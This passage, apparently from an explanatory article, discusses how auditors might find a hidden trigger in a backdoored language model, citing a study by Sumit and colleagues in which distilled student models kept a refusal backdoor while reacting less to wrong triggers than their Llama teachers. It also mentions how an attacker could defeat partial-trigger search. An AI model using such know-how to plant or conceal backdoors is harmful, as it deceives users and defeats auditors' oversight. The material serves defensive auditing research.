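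All of this requires knowing the trigger, which the screening company doesn't know. Suppose it suspects that the trigger is a combination of three words from a list of 1,000 common ones. There are about 166 million such combinations. Sumit and colleagues collected 960 replies for each string they tested, eight to each of 120 requests. Doing the same for every combination would take about 160 billion replies.

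A company that can guess the planted behavior could search for the trigger with fewer tests by measuring the behavior's probability instead of waiting for it to appear. In the French example, each trigger word multiplies the odds of a French answer by 30, so testing the 1,000 words one at a time could reveal all three. This works only if each part of the trigger has some effect on its own, which an attacker could try to prevent.

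A backdoor that also responds to wrong triggers is easier to find by chance. Sumit and colleagues' Llama teachers refused 71% of requests that ended in a meaningless string other than the trigger. The students distilled from them refused only 6% of such requests, but 97% of those with the real trigger. An auditor who didn't know the trigger would therefore have a much better chance of finding the backdoor in the teachers than in the students.
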